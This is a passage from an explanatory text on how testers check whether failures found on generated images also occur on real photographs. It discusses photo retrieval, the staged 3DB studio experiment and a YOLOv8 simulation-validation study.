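These numbers do not show what share of the failures on generated images were genuine, because the program does not report how many of those failures were not repeated on photographs. A search of billions of pictures could also find a few errors for almost any description. A tester should therefore compare the failure rate on the retrieved photographs with the rate on similar photographs without the condition, as Wiles's team did with plain queries.

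Adapting the method to a detector that misses objects would require retrieving photographs that contain the object, and someone would have to draw the reference boxes. The search also works only if somebody has photographed the condition. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that even their huge collection has too few examples of some kinds of image.

### Staging the scene

If no suitable photograph exists, a tester can sometimes set up the scene and photograph it. *3DB* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers rendered household objects in a 3D model of a real studio and ran an image classifier on the renderings. For each object, they chose five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They arranged the real objects in the studio, using a phone app to match each position and camera angle, and photographed them.

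In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Half the renderings were failures, so at least 70% of the failures must have recurred in the photographs, even if every mismatch was a failure that did not recur. The results matched more often for objects such as a bowl, a mug and a sandal than for a metal hammer and drill. The researchers suspect that the metal surfaces were not rendered accurately enough. If so, some of the failures that did not recur were spurious.

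This experiment used ordinary 3D graphics and objects that fit on a table. A generated street scene comes with no 3D model to copy, so the tester has to reproduce the suspected condition instead of the exact picture. For the car mistaken for a truck, that could mean photographing a similar car on a hill with road behind its roof, then moving the camera until only sky is behind the roof. If the detector repeatedly fails in the first position but not in the second, the failure is genuine, even if the generated image was flawed.

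In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues ran two versions of the detector YOLOv8 on real driving videos and on simulated copies of the whole road scenes. They compared average scores for each scene, which can hide disagreements about individual cars. If a detector misses ten cars in the real videos and ten different cars in the copies, the scores could be identical even though no failure has recurred. To confirm that a failure recurs, a tester would have to match the cars one by one.
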